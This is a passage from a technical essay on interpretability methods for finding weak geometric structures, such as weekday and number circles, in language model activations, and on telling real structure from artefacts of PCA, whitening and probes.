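Engels and colleagues found these few shapes by looking through plots of about 500 clusters in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral, and in Mistral they saw no other clear examples. They also ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters automatically, using the mutual information between coordinates and a test for features that are never active together. The clusters for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. When they combined the same two scores differently, the months fell to 105th. They don't know whether such features are rare or whether their method misses most of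 them.

The clusters also depend on a similarity threshold. In Mistral, the researchers linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours and cut every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5, meaning an angle above 60 degrees. A much lower threshold merged everything into one cluster, and a much higher one split the weekday cluster. At 0.5, seven directions spaced evenly around a circle would stay connected because neighbours have a similarity of 0.62, but five would not because their similarity is 0.31.

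The weekday circle is also a favourable case for the search, because the token determines the day. When Engels and colleagues coloured the plots of their top-ranked clusters by current token, all the plots showed clear patterns. Only two, for the tokens "such" and "B", seemed to show a further pattern related to the next token. The search can find shapes within the token signal, but these results are little evidence that it finds shapes that many different tokens share.

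### What sparsity adds

Capturing a direction reduces squared error by roughly how often the direction is active times the square of its typical strength. PCA also favors directions where this product is large, but it can find only as many directions as there are coordinates (768 in GPT-2 small), and they must all be perpendicular. An SAE can learn far more directions, so a strong but rare feature can get its own.

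In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set. They show that, under suitable conditions, a well-trained sparse dictionary then recovers the most common features first and adds rarer ones as it grows. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 directions had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 directions.

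Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs on five kinds of text. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched across pairs of these SAEs, while the match rate for principal components was usually zero and never above 15%. Sparse directions therefore seem to depend much less on the mix of texts than principal components do. However, the theory treats every feature as a single direction and does not cover curves.

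Sparsity helps less with a feature that is common but weak. Suppose an SAE with 60 directions learns the 50-token example, and only one direction may be active at a time. The SAE needs 50 directions for the tokens and loses most of the circle. If two directions may be active at a time, the other ten directions can spread around the circle and leave only about 3% of its variance unexplained.

An SAE limited to one active direction at a time could do equally well with 500 directions, one for each combination of a token and one of ten angles. But clustering these directions by similarity would hide the circle again, giving 50 clusters, one per token, as in the UMAP plot. This is because two directions for the same token have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, even at opposite angles, while directions for the same angle but different tokens have a similarity of about −0.01.

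An SAE can use only a limited number of directions at each token, so in a real model with many features, it may assign none to a feature that is too weak at every token. Its overall accuracy barely shows whether this has happened. An SAE that explains 86% of the variance leaves out 14%, about 15 times the circle's share in the example, and a few massive activations can also inflate the accuracy.

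### How sparse autoencoders divide up a curve

Even when an SAE does reconstruct a curve, it may scatter it over many features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, define the ideal case, which they call capture. If a shape lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace, then a fixed group $S$ of at most $k$ features should rebuild every point $x$ on it to within a small error:

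$$\Big\|x-\sum_{i\in S} z_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|\le\varepsilon .$$

There are two other ways to cover the same shape.

| | Features used for the whole shape | Features active at one point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | about as many as the shape has dimensions | all of them |
| Shattering | many | one or a few, different in each region |
| Dilution | many | a larger group that overlaps with those of nearby points |

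Good reconstruction is possible in all three cases. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised encoder achieves capture if $k$ of the directions span the subspace and every pair of directions in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$. This limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions. The directions that Engels and colleagues found around their artificial circle are far more similar than the limit for a circle allows.

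To test these ideas on data with a known structure, the researchers built artificial activations from 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each 128-dimensional activation was the sum of points on four of the shapes. They then trained SAEs that allowed between 3 and 25 active features. SAEs with very few active features shattered the shapes, and those with many diluted them. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active features, but the statistical links between features of the same shape were clearest with about 8 to 16. The higher range makes sense because four of these shapes together span about ten dimensions on average.

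This benchmark tests how an SAE divides up shapes of equal size, but not whether it would find a shape with much less variance than the others, because Bhalla and colleagues rescaled all the shapes to the same size and added almost no noise. Without rescaling, the coordinates of a rolled-up sheet would have reached about 14, while the smallest circle would have had a radius of 0.5, and Bhalla and colleagues expected the SAE to treat such small shapes as noise.

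For a real model, the researchers used activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and five types of SAE, all of which explained at least 85% of the variance. They studied variables such as temperature, age, colour and year, mostly with fixed templates like "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". PCA showed smooth shapes in these prompts because little else varied. The researchers then rebuilt each shape from the SAE features that explained it best, adding one at a time. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the shape's number of dimensions, which indicates dilution.

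Most SAEs represented years with a mix of features for the last digit, which respond every ten years, and features for the decade. A researcher who looked at only one of these features would not see that the years lie on a helix. Individual features also differed considerably between SAEs, but the features each SAE used for a given shape, taken together, carried very similar information about position on it.

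### Grouping features by when they are active

Similarity of direction is therefore an unreliable way to group the features that belong to one structure. In capture, the few features that span a shape may be nearly perpendicular. In shattering, features for distant parts of a curve may point in quite different directions, and only a chain of intermediate features connects them.

Bhalla and colleagues instead use the pattern of which features are active together. They set $s_i=1$ if feature $i$ is active and $s_i=-1$ otherwise, then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

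$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_is_j+\sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active. After controlling for all other features, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Capture gives mostly positive couplings within a shape, shattering gives mostly negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture. The method groups features with strong couplings of either sign, then uses PCA to check that each group has few dimensions.

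This grouping does not depend on a feature's strength, so a weak structure is at no disadvantage once it has features that switch on and off reliably. But the SAE must first learn those features, and its training still favours large signals.

In a small comparison, the researchers took the three best features for each of colours, days and temperature, and checked which measures grouped the nine features correctly. The Ising couplings clearly did, as did a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is. Similarity of direction and the correlation between strengths both failed.

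The Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels when applied to a whole SAE of Llama. It also found a shape nobody had been looking for, related to measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. The researchers still regard the approach as a workaround, because many features respond to several things at once, and dilution in particular doesn't produce well-defined groups.

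### Regions with their own directions

An SAE uses the same dictionary everywhere in activation space. A mixture of factor analysers, the type of model in *From Directions to Regions*, divides the space into regions and gives each region its own directions. An activation in region $k$ has the form

$$x=\mu_k+W_k z+\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_k$ span its main local directions, and $z$ gives the position along them. The noise $\varepsilon$ has a separate variance for each coordinate. Training adjusts all regions together to make the observed activations as probable as possible. The researchers used 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions with ten local directions each.

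If each region corresponds to one token, then $\mu_k$ is roughly the mean activation of that token. The model in effect subtracts token means and fits the directions of largest remaining variation, and nobody has to tell it that token identity is the nuisance variable. In the 50-token example, the two main local directions in every region would span the plane of the circle.

The result depends on how closely the regions follow tokens. A region that covers nine tokens needs eight directions for the differences between them, which leaves two for the circle. With ten or more tokens, fewer than two remain, so the circle no longer fits. Regions follow tokens more closely in Gemma-2-2B, especially when there are more regions, than in Llama-3.1-8B, where most regions remained broad and thematic even with 32,000 of them.

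One narrow region in Llama centres on the word "National". Its local directions include one associated with sports leagues, another with committees and congresses, and another with historic registers. A plot of all tokens would probably not show these differences in context. But the local directions of narrow regions more often reflect form, such as capitals and punctuation, than meaning, so the largest source of variance left after removing the token's identity may not be interesting.

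A test with known variables suggests that the local part can matter a lot. In multiple-choice questions, the variable was a pointer to the position of the correct answer. The test used labels to pick the centres and directions that best controlled this pointer, then measured how often changing them changed Gemma's answer as intended. The success rate was 80% with both centres and local directions available, but 39% with centres alone. For facts about places, such as which continent a city is in, centres alone did just as well as both together.

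The mixture model did better than PCA on the place questions in both models. On continents in Gemma, for example, it scored 85.7% and PCA scored 70.0%. PCA did better on the multiple-choice pointer in Llama, with 74.3% against 70.5%. The test uses labels to choose among directions, so it shows that useful directions are present but not that someone without labels would notice them.

When a shape spans several regions, a researcher also has to reassemble it. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% had at least one region on the same theme among their three nearest neighbours, and for 20% all three were on the same theme. The weekday circle could appear as seven neighbouring regions, and a researcher would then have to plot their centres. In the 50-token example, each region would contain its own copy of the full ring. The local coordinates can be rotated differently in each region, but the planes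 all lie in the same activation space, unlike the islands in a UMAP plot, so a researcher can check that they coincide.

### Splitting the space into independent subspaces

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, the division applies to directions instead of activations. The method rotates the whole space with a matrix $R$ and cuts the rotated coordinates into groups, so that every activation has one part in each subspace. It chooses $R$ to minimise

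$$\frac1N\sum_{s}\sum_{n}\big\|(Rx_n)^{(s)}-(Rx_{n^*})^{(s)}\big\|,$$

where $(\cdot)^{(s)}$ is the part in subspace $s$, and $x_{n^*}$ is the activation whose part in that subspace is nearest to that of $x_n$.

An example with two unrelated variables shows why this works. Suppose one has three possible values, each with its own direction in a horizontal plane, and the other has two values along the vertical axis. Seen from above, all points fall on three lines, and every point has close neighbours. A plane that mixes the vertical axis with a horizontal one contains many combinations of the two variables, so the points are more spread out and their nearest neighbours are further away.

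The method starts with many small subspaces of equal size and merges two of them when the mutual information between them stays high. Mutual information does not depend on scale, so a weak signal can count as much as a strong one at this stage. Large signals still have more influence on the choice of $R$, because the distances in the formula depend on scale.

The researchers tested the result in GPT-2 small using five pieces of information whose role earlier studies had established, such as the identity of the previous token. For each one, they replaced the value in one subspace at a time with the value from a different text and measured the effect on the model's predictions. They used the Gini coefficient to score how concentrated the effect was. It is 0 when all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 when a single subspace accounts for nearly all of the effect.

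| Way of choosing subspaces | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour method | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE directions | 0.56 |
| PCA, largest variances in the smallest subspace | 0.38 |
| PCA, smallest variances in the smallest subspace | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |

The researchers used these same tests to choose their method's settings, so its scores may be somewhat inflated. Still, PCA's low scores fit the rest of the evidence that grouping directions by variance splits up a piece of information or mixes it with others.

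For one occurrence of the word "a" in layer 4, separate subspaces held the current token, the previous token ("under"), the position in the text (around 118) and the topic (licences and permission). PCA within the topic subspace would pick up little variation from the current token.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method also separated two ways of answering a question. The prompts contained a false statement about a famous person, and the model could either repeat it or rely on what it had learned in training. The model repeated the false statement about 60% of the time. It did so every time when the researchers replaced one 256-dimensional subspace, out of 1,536 dimensions, with its value from prompts about an invented person.

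The method's main weakness for finding shapes is that its subspaces are large. The smallest had 32 dimensions at the start of training, so a circle could share its subspace with 30 or more other directions, and PCA within that subspace might still not rank it first. The researchers expect variables with few values, such as sentiment, to occupy much smaller subspaces. The method also assumes that the subspaces are perpendicular, which may not be true of real features.

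### Blocks instead of single directions

A block-sparse featurizer builds small subspaces into the dictionary itself. Its directions come in fixed groups, or blocks, and the limit applies to the number of active blocks. Within an active block, all directions may be used freely. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) sets out a simple variant in which each block $g$ has a matrix $D_g$ with perpendicular rows of length 1. The featurizer computes

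$$z_g=D_g x$$

for every block, keeps the $k$ blocks for which $\|z_g\|$ is largest, and rebuilds the activation as the sum of $D_g^\top z_g$ over those blocks. A whole circle can then occupy one block, and the coordinates $z_g$ show directly where on the circle an activation lies.

Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that blocks recovered artificial shapes much better than an ordinary SAE, even when they compared one block's directions with an equal number of the SAE's best directions. Allowing negative strengths also helped. An SAE with two perpendicular directions and only positive strengths can reach a quarter of a plane, unless it shifts the origin.

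Block sparsity still favours large signals, because the featurizer selects blocks by their length and training minimises squared error. In the 50-token example, the token part of an activation has a length of about 10 and the circle part a length of 1, so the circle would never be selected with only one active block. It would be selected with two if the token information fits into a single block, because noise in a 16-dimensional block has a length of only about 0.4. In a real activation, the circle would have to be longer than all but $k-1$ of the other parts. Blocks do keep a structure together if it is strong enough to be selected.

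The results on trained networks come from models that process or generate images. In the paper *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), all three variants of the method described activations more compactly than single directions did. Each of the 32,000 blocks in the vision model DINOv3 had room for 16 dimensions, but the effective number was typically between two and four.

This count is also sensitive to variance because it is the stable rank, the total variance in a block divided by the largest variance along any direction. A block with a variance of 10 for overall intensity and 0.5 in each of a circle's two directions would have a stable rank of only 1.1. The count may therefore understate how much structure some blocks contain.

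In InceptionV1, an older vision model, for example, single features had obscured a structure. Researchers had long known of neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. Fel and colleagues found one block that follows a curve's rotation continuously. Some of its directions complete a cycle every 360 degrees of rotation and others every 180 degrees, which explains why certain neurons respond equally to a curve and its reversed form.

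### Directions that change slowly

The order of tokens in a text provides another way to separate signals without labels. The current token usually changes at every step, while the topic or style of a document stays much the same for many tokens. A search for slow directions looks for unit vectors $v$ that maximise

$$\frac{v^\top C_{\text{lag}}\,v}{v^\top C_0\,v},$$

where $C_0$ is the ordinary covariance matrix of the activations and $C_{\text{lag}}$ is the covariance between activations several positions apart, averaged over a range of distances. The denominator cancels the scale of a signal, so a direction gains nothing from having a large variance.

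Suppose successive tokens in the 50-token example are independent and the angle drifts slowly through the text. The ratio is then about zero for token directions and close to 1 for the circle's directions. If the radius shrank from 1 to 0.2, the circle's ratio would still be about two thirds, and its directions would still rank first. This approach depends less on variance than the others described here, but it works only for variables that persist from one token to the next.

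A preliminary search of this kind used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 5,000 web documents. For each direction, it measured how many tokens apart two positions can be before their activations along that direction are no longer clearly correlated. This distance was at most one token for nine in ten of the leading 256 principal components, the same as for random directions. For the top tenth of the slow directions, it was 17 tokens or more. Shuffling the tokens within each document reduced that figure to one token, so the persistence depends on word order, not just on which words a document contains.

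About 31 directions accounted for most of the effect. The top 31 principal components contain only 9% of the subspace these directions span, compared with 1.3% of a random subspace of the same size. The top 256 components contain 52%. Keeping only the first few components, as is usual, would therefore miss nearly all of the subspace.

The slow directions are nevertheless closely tied to high-variance directions. Removing an equal number of leading principal components destroyed the persistence as completely as removing the slow directions did. Principal components are uncorrelated with each other at the same position, but the value of one can still predict that of another several tokens later. A slow direction combines many components linked in this way, although each changes quickly by itself.

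So far, these directions seem to track the type of website, its formatting, its style and traces of how the text was collected. Position in the text also changes slowly, so it could rank near the top too. A variable that changes from one word to the next, such as the day in a list of weekdays, would rank low even if the model represents it clearly. The search returns a ranked list of directions, so a researcher would still have to plot combinations of them to find a curve.

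## Telling a hidden structure from an artefact

A search through enough combinations of directions will find a curve even in random data. Suppose a researcher has 400 activations of pure noise, each with 4,096 coordinates, and wants a plot in which they lie on a circle in some chosen order. Each axis of the plot is a direction with 4,096 adjustable numbers that must satisfy only 400 linear equations, one per activation, so an exact solution exists for any order.

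More data limits this freedom. With $n$ activations, the best linear fit to a random label in $k$ dimensions explains about $k/(n-1)$ of the label's variance. That is 10% for 10,000 activations in 1,000 dimensions, and 0.5% if the researcher searches only 50 dimensions. Projection pursuit is the search for interesting projections. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) explains that if points of pure Gaussian noise greatly outnumber the dimensions, every projection onto a few dimensions looks Gaussian. When the two numbers are comparable, some projections look non-Gaussian, but they can depart from a Gaussian only by a limited amount. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) cites a result that such projections can even resemble a distribution chosen in advance.

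A correct order can also arise by chance. Seven points around a centre have 360 possible cyclic orders, not counting rotations and reflections, so a random plane shows the weekdays in calendar order about once in 360 tries. PCA on seven averages gives six components and so 15 pairs to plot, and the chance that at least one pair shows the correct order is about 4%. A search through 1,000 random planes would find about three that do. A correct order for the months is much stronger evidence, because twelve points have almost 20 million possible orders.

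### Arches and waves from ordered data

PCA can also draw a smooth curve from data that have an order but no particular shape. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied walks in which every step goes in a random direction. If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost perpendicular, so the squared distance between two points is proportional to the number of steps between them. PCA coordinates depend only on such distances. For a long walk of $n$ steps, the coordinate of step $t$ on component $k$ and that component's share of the variance are

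$$\text{coordinate}\propto\frac1k\cos\frac{\pi k t}{n},\qquad \text{share}=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The first component holds 61% of the variance and the second 15%. Since $\cos 2\varphi=2\cos^2\varphi-1$, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, which looks like an arch. In a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the plots matched the predicted curves closely.

The class means of an ordered variable can behave like a random walk if each mean differs from the previous one by a small step in a new direction. For character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, six components explained 95% of the variance among the means, compared with an expected 91% for a random walk. For the same task in Llama-3.1-8B, three components explained 96.8%, compared with 83% for a random walk. The large shares are therefore weak evidence of a special curve, at least in Claude. Better evidence is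 that replacing one count's mean with another's changed where the model broke the line.

If the walk returns to its starting point, the waves come in pairs with equal variance, and plotting the first pair gives a circle. With seven averages, this pair accounts for about 66% of the variance. A weekday circle in a plot of class means therefore shows that neighbouring days, including Sunday and Monday, have similar activations. The circle's roundness adds little to that finding.

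Arches also appear when large distances are compressed. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, measured how often 401 members of the US House of Representatives disagreed in 669 votes. They converted each disagreement rate $d$ to $1-e^{-d}$, which flattens out as $d$ grows, and used multidimensional scaling to map the members at roughly those distances. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

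In their model, the members of a party stand at equal intervals along a straight line. With exact distances, the method would recover the line. With compressed distances, a member at position $u$ between 0 and 1 gets coordinates proportional to

$$\sin\!\big(3.67(u-\tfrac12)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\!\big(6.39(u-\tfrac12)\big),$$

apart from a constant shift, and these trace an arch. *Horseshoes in multi-dimensional scaling* demonstrates the effect with a short program that makes large distances level off. The order along the arch is real, but the bend comes from the compression. Activations could have the same property. If each feature responds only to a short range of counts, two distant counts share no active features, and the distance between them hardly depends on how far apart they are.

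Even a real order may not follow the variable a researcher has in mind. The order of the House members mostly agreed with separate ratings of how liberal they were. But two Republicans with the same rating were far apart in the order, because they had cast their few liberal votes on different bills.

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with recordings of brain activity. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss the "phantom oscillations" that the researcher Shinn described. PCA produces these waves from signals that vary smoothly in time or space, or that contain the same event with different delays. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the case of delays. Suppose every neuron $i$ responds with the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, scaled by $a_i$ and shifted by a small time $\tau_i$. Then

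$$y_i(t)=a_i z(t+\tau_i)\approx a_i z(t)+a_i\tau_i z'(t).$$

Without the shifts, PCA would find one component. The shifts add a second, which follows the slope of the bell, so it rises and then dips like a wave. In a language model, directions that respond a token or two apart could have the same effect.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) says that in phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency and lower frequencies explain more variance. The study found patterns that didn't fit this description in networks trained on modular arithmetic and nuclear physics. In one network, the leading components separated even from odd numbers of protons. Smoothness alone would not produce such a rapid alternation in the leading components.

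### Methods that impose a shape

The risk is greater when a method is designed to find one particular shape. Dyer and Kording mention jPCA, a variant of PCA that is designed to find rotations and can find them in data that contain none. Fourier probes and supervised scaling could likewise produce a circle from noise if a researcher plotted the same activations used to fit them.

Testing on new activations removes this problem, but a probe can still succeed by learning only which token has which label. Suppose that in the 50-token example, a researcher assigns each token a random angle and trains a Fourier probe to predict it. The 50 token vectors point in different enough directions that a linear function can give each one any value. On new activations of the same tokens, the probe would reach an $R^2$ of more than 99%, slightly better than for the real circle, and the plot would show a clean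 ring even though the angles mean nothing.

### Perpendicular concepts from made-up categories

Transforming the data can also produce the expected result by itself. A 2024 paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, reported that in the unembedding matrix of Google's Gemma-2B, the direction for a concept such as "animal" is perpendicular to the direction from "animal" to "mammal". It also reported that categories of the same kind form the corners of a polytope, a many-dimensional version of a triangle or pyramid.

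The blog post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis with the original code on data that should not show perpendicular directions or polytopes. Words for joy were nearly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although opposites ought to point in opposite directions. Categories filled with random objects, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", also produced both patterns, as did real animal categories in a random, untrained matrix.

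The explanation lies mainly in a step called whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions:

$$g(u)=\Sigma^{-1/2}(u-\bar u),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors and $\bar u$ is their mean. In a space with at least as many dimensions as vocabulary items, whitening can make all the vectors perpendicular. Any grouping then looks like a hierarchy. For three perpendicular unit vectors with average $m=(e_1+e_2+e_3)/3$,

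$$m\cdot(e_1-m)=\tfrac13-\tfrac13=0,$$

whatever the three words mean. Real vocabularies are larger than the space, but random vectors with 2,048 coordinates are still almost perpendicular, with cosines of about 0.02 in size. Polytopes are just as easy to obtain, because a few points in so many dimensions almost never have another point between them.

A reader commenting on the post raised a separate doubt about the plot of animals and mammals. The researchers computed the axes from the same words they plotted, so mammals would land in the expected corner even if Gemma didn't represent the hierarchy. Gemma may still represent it, but this plot is little evidence that it does.

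*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses a more demanding comparison. It takes small trees of 15 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and predicts how similar every pair should be. It then measures how well the $k$ main directions of the predicted similarities, $U_k$, overlap with those of the model's vectors, $V_k$:

$$g(k)=\frac1k\,\|U_k^\top V_k\|_F^2 .$$

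A random subspace would score $k/15$ on average. The study also computes the score after shuffling concepts across the whole vocabulary and after shuffling them only within each tree. Shuffling within trees keeps the same vectors, so a higher score for the true arrangement must come from how concepts are matched to vectors.

### Shuffled labels, random subspaces and random networks

Every search for a hidden structure needs a baseline of this kind. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the whole method on randomised versions of the network. Its title alludes to a brain-scanning experiment in which careless statistics seemed to show activity in a dead fish. If the real network scores $T$ and $B$ randomised ones score $T_1,\dots,T_B$, the p-value is

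$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

With 99 randomised runs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. If the original result was the best of 1,000 clusters, $T_b$ must also be the best of 1,000 in its run, since otherwise the comparison would not account for choosing the best cluster.

The properties a baseline preserves matter as much as the number of runs. An untrained network still has a different embedding for every token, so it can reveal structures that come from token identity alone. But it lacks the massive activations and learned similarities between words that could produce a pattern in a trained network. Shuffling labels across individual activations breaks the link between token and label, so the probe in the random-angle example would easily beat this baseline. A better baseline shuffles labels between tokens, giving all occurrences of a token the same new label. The random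 angles would then do no better than their shuffled versions.

If the variable depends on context, the researcher can scramble the contexts. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) does this when comparing how different language models arrange the same words. Its baseline randomly reassigns words among six sentence templates, which destroys the meaning of the context. The arrangements were much more similar across models in real contexts than in scrambled ones at every layer, and the gap widened with depth. Token identity and position can't explain the gap, because the baseline preserves both.

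Random subspaces are an easy baseline to beat. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* replaces part of an activation with the same part of another activation that has a different label, then measures how much a probe's accuracy falls. For Python indentation in Gemma-2-2B, swapping the three main directions of the class means lowered accuracy from 93% to 43%, while swapping three random directions had no effect. But three random directions hold only about 0.1% of the variance in that model, so swapping them hardly changes the activation. Directions with as much variance as the ones under study would be a fairer comparison.

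Bracket depth passed the same test, with a fall from 50% to 15%, even though its probe seemed to rely partly on which bracket characters were present. The test shows where the information is concentrated, but it doesn't rule out a token shortcut, because the information a shortcut uses can be concentrated too.

### New tokens, spellings and templates

Leaving whole tokens out of the fit and then testing on them exposes such shortcuts. In the random-angle example, a held-out token would land near the centre of the ring, because its vector has no particular relation to the other 50. If the angle were a real variable shared by all tokens, the held-out token's activations would fall on the ring in the right places.

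With only seven weekdays, leaving out one day tests very little, so it is better to leave out a spelling or a language. A researcher could fit the circle to the English names and then check where the abbreviations and the French names fall. If the French names were matched to the days at random, one name per day, there would be a 1 in 5,040 chance of all seven being correct. Spellings that share tokens or letters with the training words, as "Tue" does with "Tuesday", are a weaker test than names in a different script. For a variable with many values, such as a year, the researcher can leave out a whole range and check whether the curve passes through the gap in the right place.

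Testing on new prompt templates guards against patterns that come from the wording of a prompt. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the number circles in Llama-3.1-8B only on additions, but the probes also worked on questions about weekdays and months, so the circles could hardly have come from the format of the addition prompts.

### Seeds and layers

A structure that appears in separately trained models, or in repeated runs of a method, is less likely to be an accident of one run, but it could still be a systematic artefact. PCA produces the same arch from almost every long random walk, so finding that arch in ten models would not be surprising. Each repetition therefore needs its own baseline.

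Neighbouring layers are even less independent, because each layer adds its output to the same residual stream. A circle at layer 18 will usually still be there at layer 19, even if layer 19 does nothing with it. The layer where a structure first appears is more informative. A pattern that is already complete in the embeddings probably comes from the token. If a pattern first appears halfway through the network, at a position whose token never changes, it must have come from the context.

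### Whether a direction with little variance matters

A structure can pass all these tests without affecting what the model does. A sceptic could add that most low-variance directions are unimportant, so a newly found one probably is too. This is a reasonable starting assumption, since most of the hidden dimensions in Lampinen and colleagues' perceptron had no effect on its answers.

But neither variance nor probe accuracy shows whether later layers use a particular direction. The researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

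The size of the change matters. In the 50-token example, a noise direction has a standard deviation of 0.1, so pushing an activation one unit along it moves it ten standard deviations. The same push along a token direction is well under one standard deviation. A large effect from the first push may only show that the network fails on activations that don't normally occur. Swapping in the value from another real example keeps the change within the normal range, although *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* warns that swapping a subspace can also activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

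### Moving an activation along the curve

If a model uses a curve, moving an activation along it should change the output step by step. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They reduced the activations at layer 28 to 64 principal components, averaged them by correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities, averaged the same way.

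To move the answer from Tuesday to Friday, for example, they replaced the activation with each of 50 points, either along the curve or along a straight line between the two averages. They repeated this for every pair of answers and averaged over 16 prompts. The most likely answer passed through Wednesday and Thursday along the curve, but tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line.

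They measured how unnatural the outputs were by adding up, along each path, the distance from the output probabilities $p$ to the nearest point $q$ on the output curve,

$$d(p,q)=-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}.$$

They also used optimisation to find activations that would move the output along its own curve, then compared the resulting path with the activation curve. In the table, a lower distance and a higher $R^2$ are better.

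| Task | Distance, curve | Distance, straight line | $R^2$ with the curve, path found from outputs | $R^2$ with the curve, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, the straight line took the outputs 2.8 times as far from their natural range as the curve did. Part of this difference comes from how the paths were built, because the curve from Tuesday to Friday, unlike the straight line, passes through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday. A path of short straight segments through the same averages might do about as well, so the comparison is weak evidence for the curve's exact shape between them. The backward test is stronger evidence because it doesn't use those averages to find the path, although it searched only 32 of the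 64 components and measured the match only in directions that the curve covers.

Layer 28 is also near the end of a 32-layer model, where activations largely reflect the upcoming prediction, so we should expect some resemblance between the two curves. Because the method begins with PCA, it tests a structure that has already been found and would discard any structure outside the top 64 components.

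Wurgaft and colleagues also used a grid of unrelated words like the one Park and colleagues had taught Llama in the prompt. They fitted a surface through the averages for a 5-by-5 grid. Moving an activation along one grid direction changed the predicted position in that direction and hardly changed it in the other. The grid's arrangement was arbitrary, so neither token identity nor familiar word meanings can explain this result.

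### Removing the directions

The opposite experiment removes a structure to test whether the model still works without it. The simplest version subtracts the part of each activation that lies along the structure's directions.

Yudin (2026), in *Algorithms in a real LLM*, applied this to the number circles in Llama-3.1-8B, after first reproducing the main findings of Feucht and colleagues. Probes at layer 18 again found circles for the same six periods, and setting the circles to a different number made the model give the matching answer in 60% of additions (chance was 4%) and 55% of weekday questions (chance was 14%). Moving along a curve through the weekday averages also worked, while the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Friday produced "Sunday".

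Deleting the circles had much less effect. Removing the twelve probe directions at layer 18 lowered accuracy from 69% to 67% on weekdays, from 66% to 62% on months and from 92% to 86% on addition. Yudin then trained new probes on what was left and found circles of similar quality for two more rounds. He had to remove about 36 directions before the probes failed.

Yudin then trained separate probes at each layer from 15 to 22 and removed their directions.

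| Directions removed | Weekday accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| The original twelve at layer 18 | 67% |
| Twelve from the separate probes, at layer 18, 19 or 20 alone | about 25% |
| Twelve at every layer from 15 to 22 | 29% |
| Chance | 14% |

The single-layer deletions didn't affect answers to questions about capital cities, so the damage was specific to counting. Yudin concludes that the model has several copies of the circles, both within a layer and across neighbouring layers, along with other ways of counting that the probes can't detect.

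The copies within layer 18 would explain why removing the first twelve directions did so little, but the rest of the table is harder to explain. Removing another twelve directions at the same layer lowered accuracy by more than 40 points, and Yudin doesn't say why the two sets differ so much. If layers 19 and 20 held independent copies, removing the directions from one layer should also do little damage, and removing them from all of these layers should do more. The apparent copies may partly be the same signal travelling along the residual stream.

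Most of the original finding still holds. The circles exist at layer 18, and changing them changes the answer, but the model doesn't need those particular twelve directions. Feucht and colleagues had enlarged the circles tenfold to steer the model. Yudin enlarged them fivefold instead, which raised the success rate from 45% to 65% on weekdays and from 66% to 79% on months. Changing the circles at five layers at once, with a factor of ten at each, reduced success on weekdays to 6%.

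The small effect of removing the twelve directions is also consistent with the large effect Feucht and colleagues saw when they switched off 28 neurons at layer 18. Those neurons help write the circles, so switching them off may damage several copies at once. Before concluding from a deletion's small effect that the model doesn't use the structure, a researcher should train a new probe on what remains and look for an earlier point where a single change would affect every copy.
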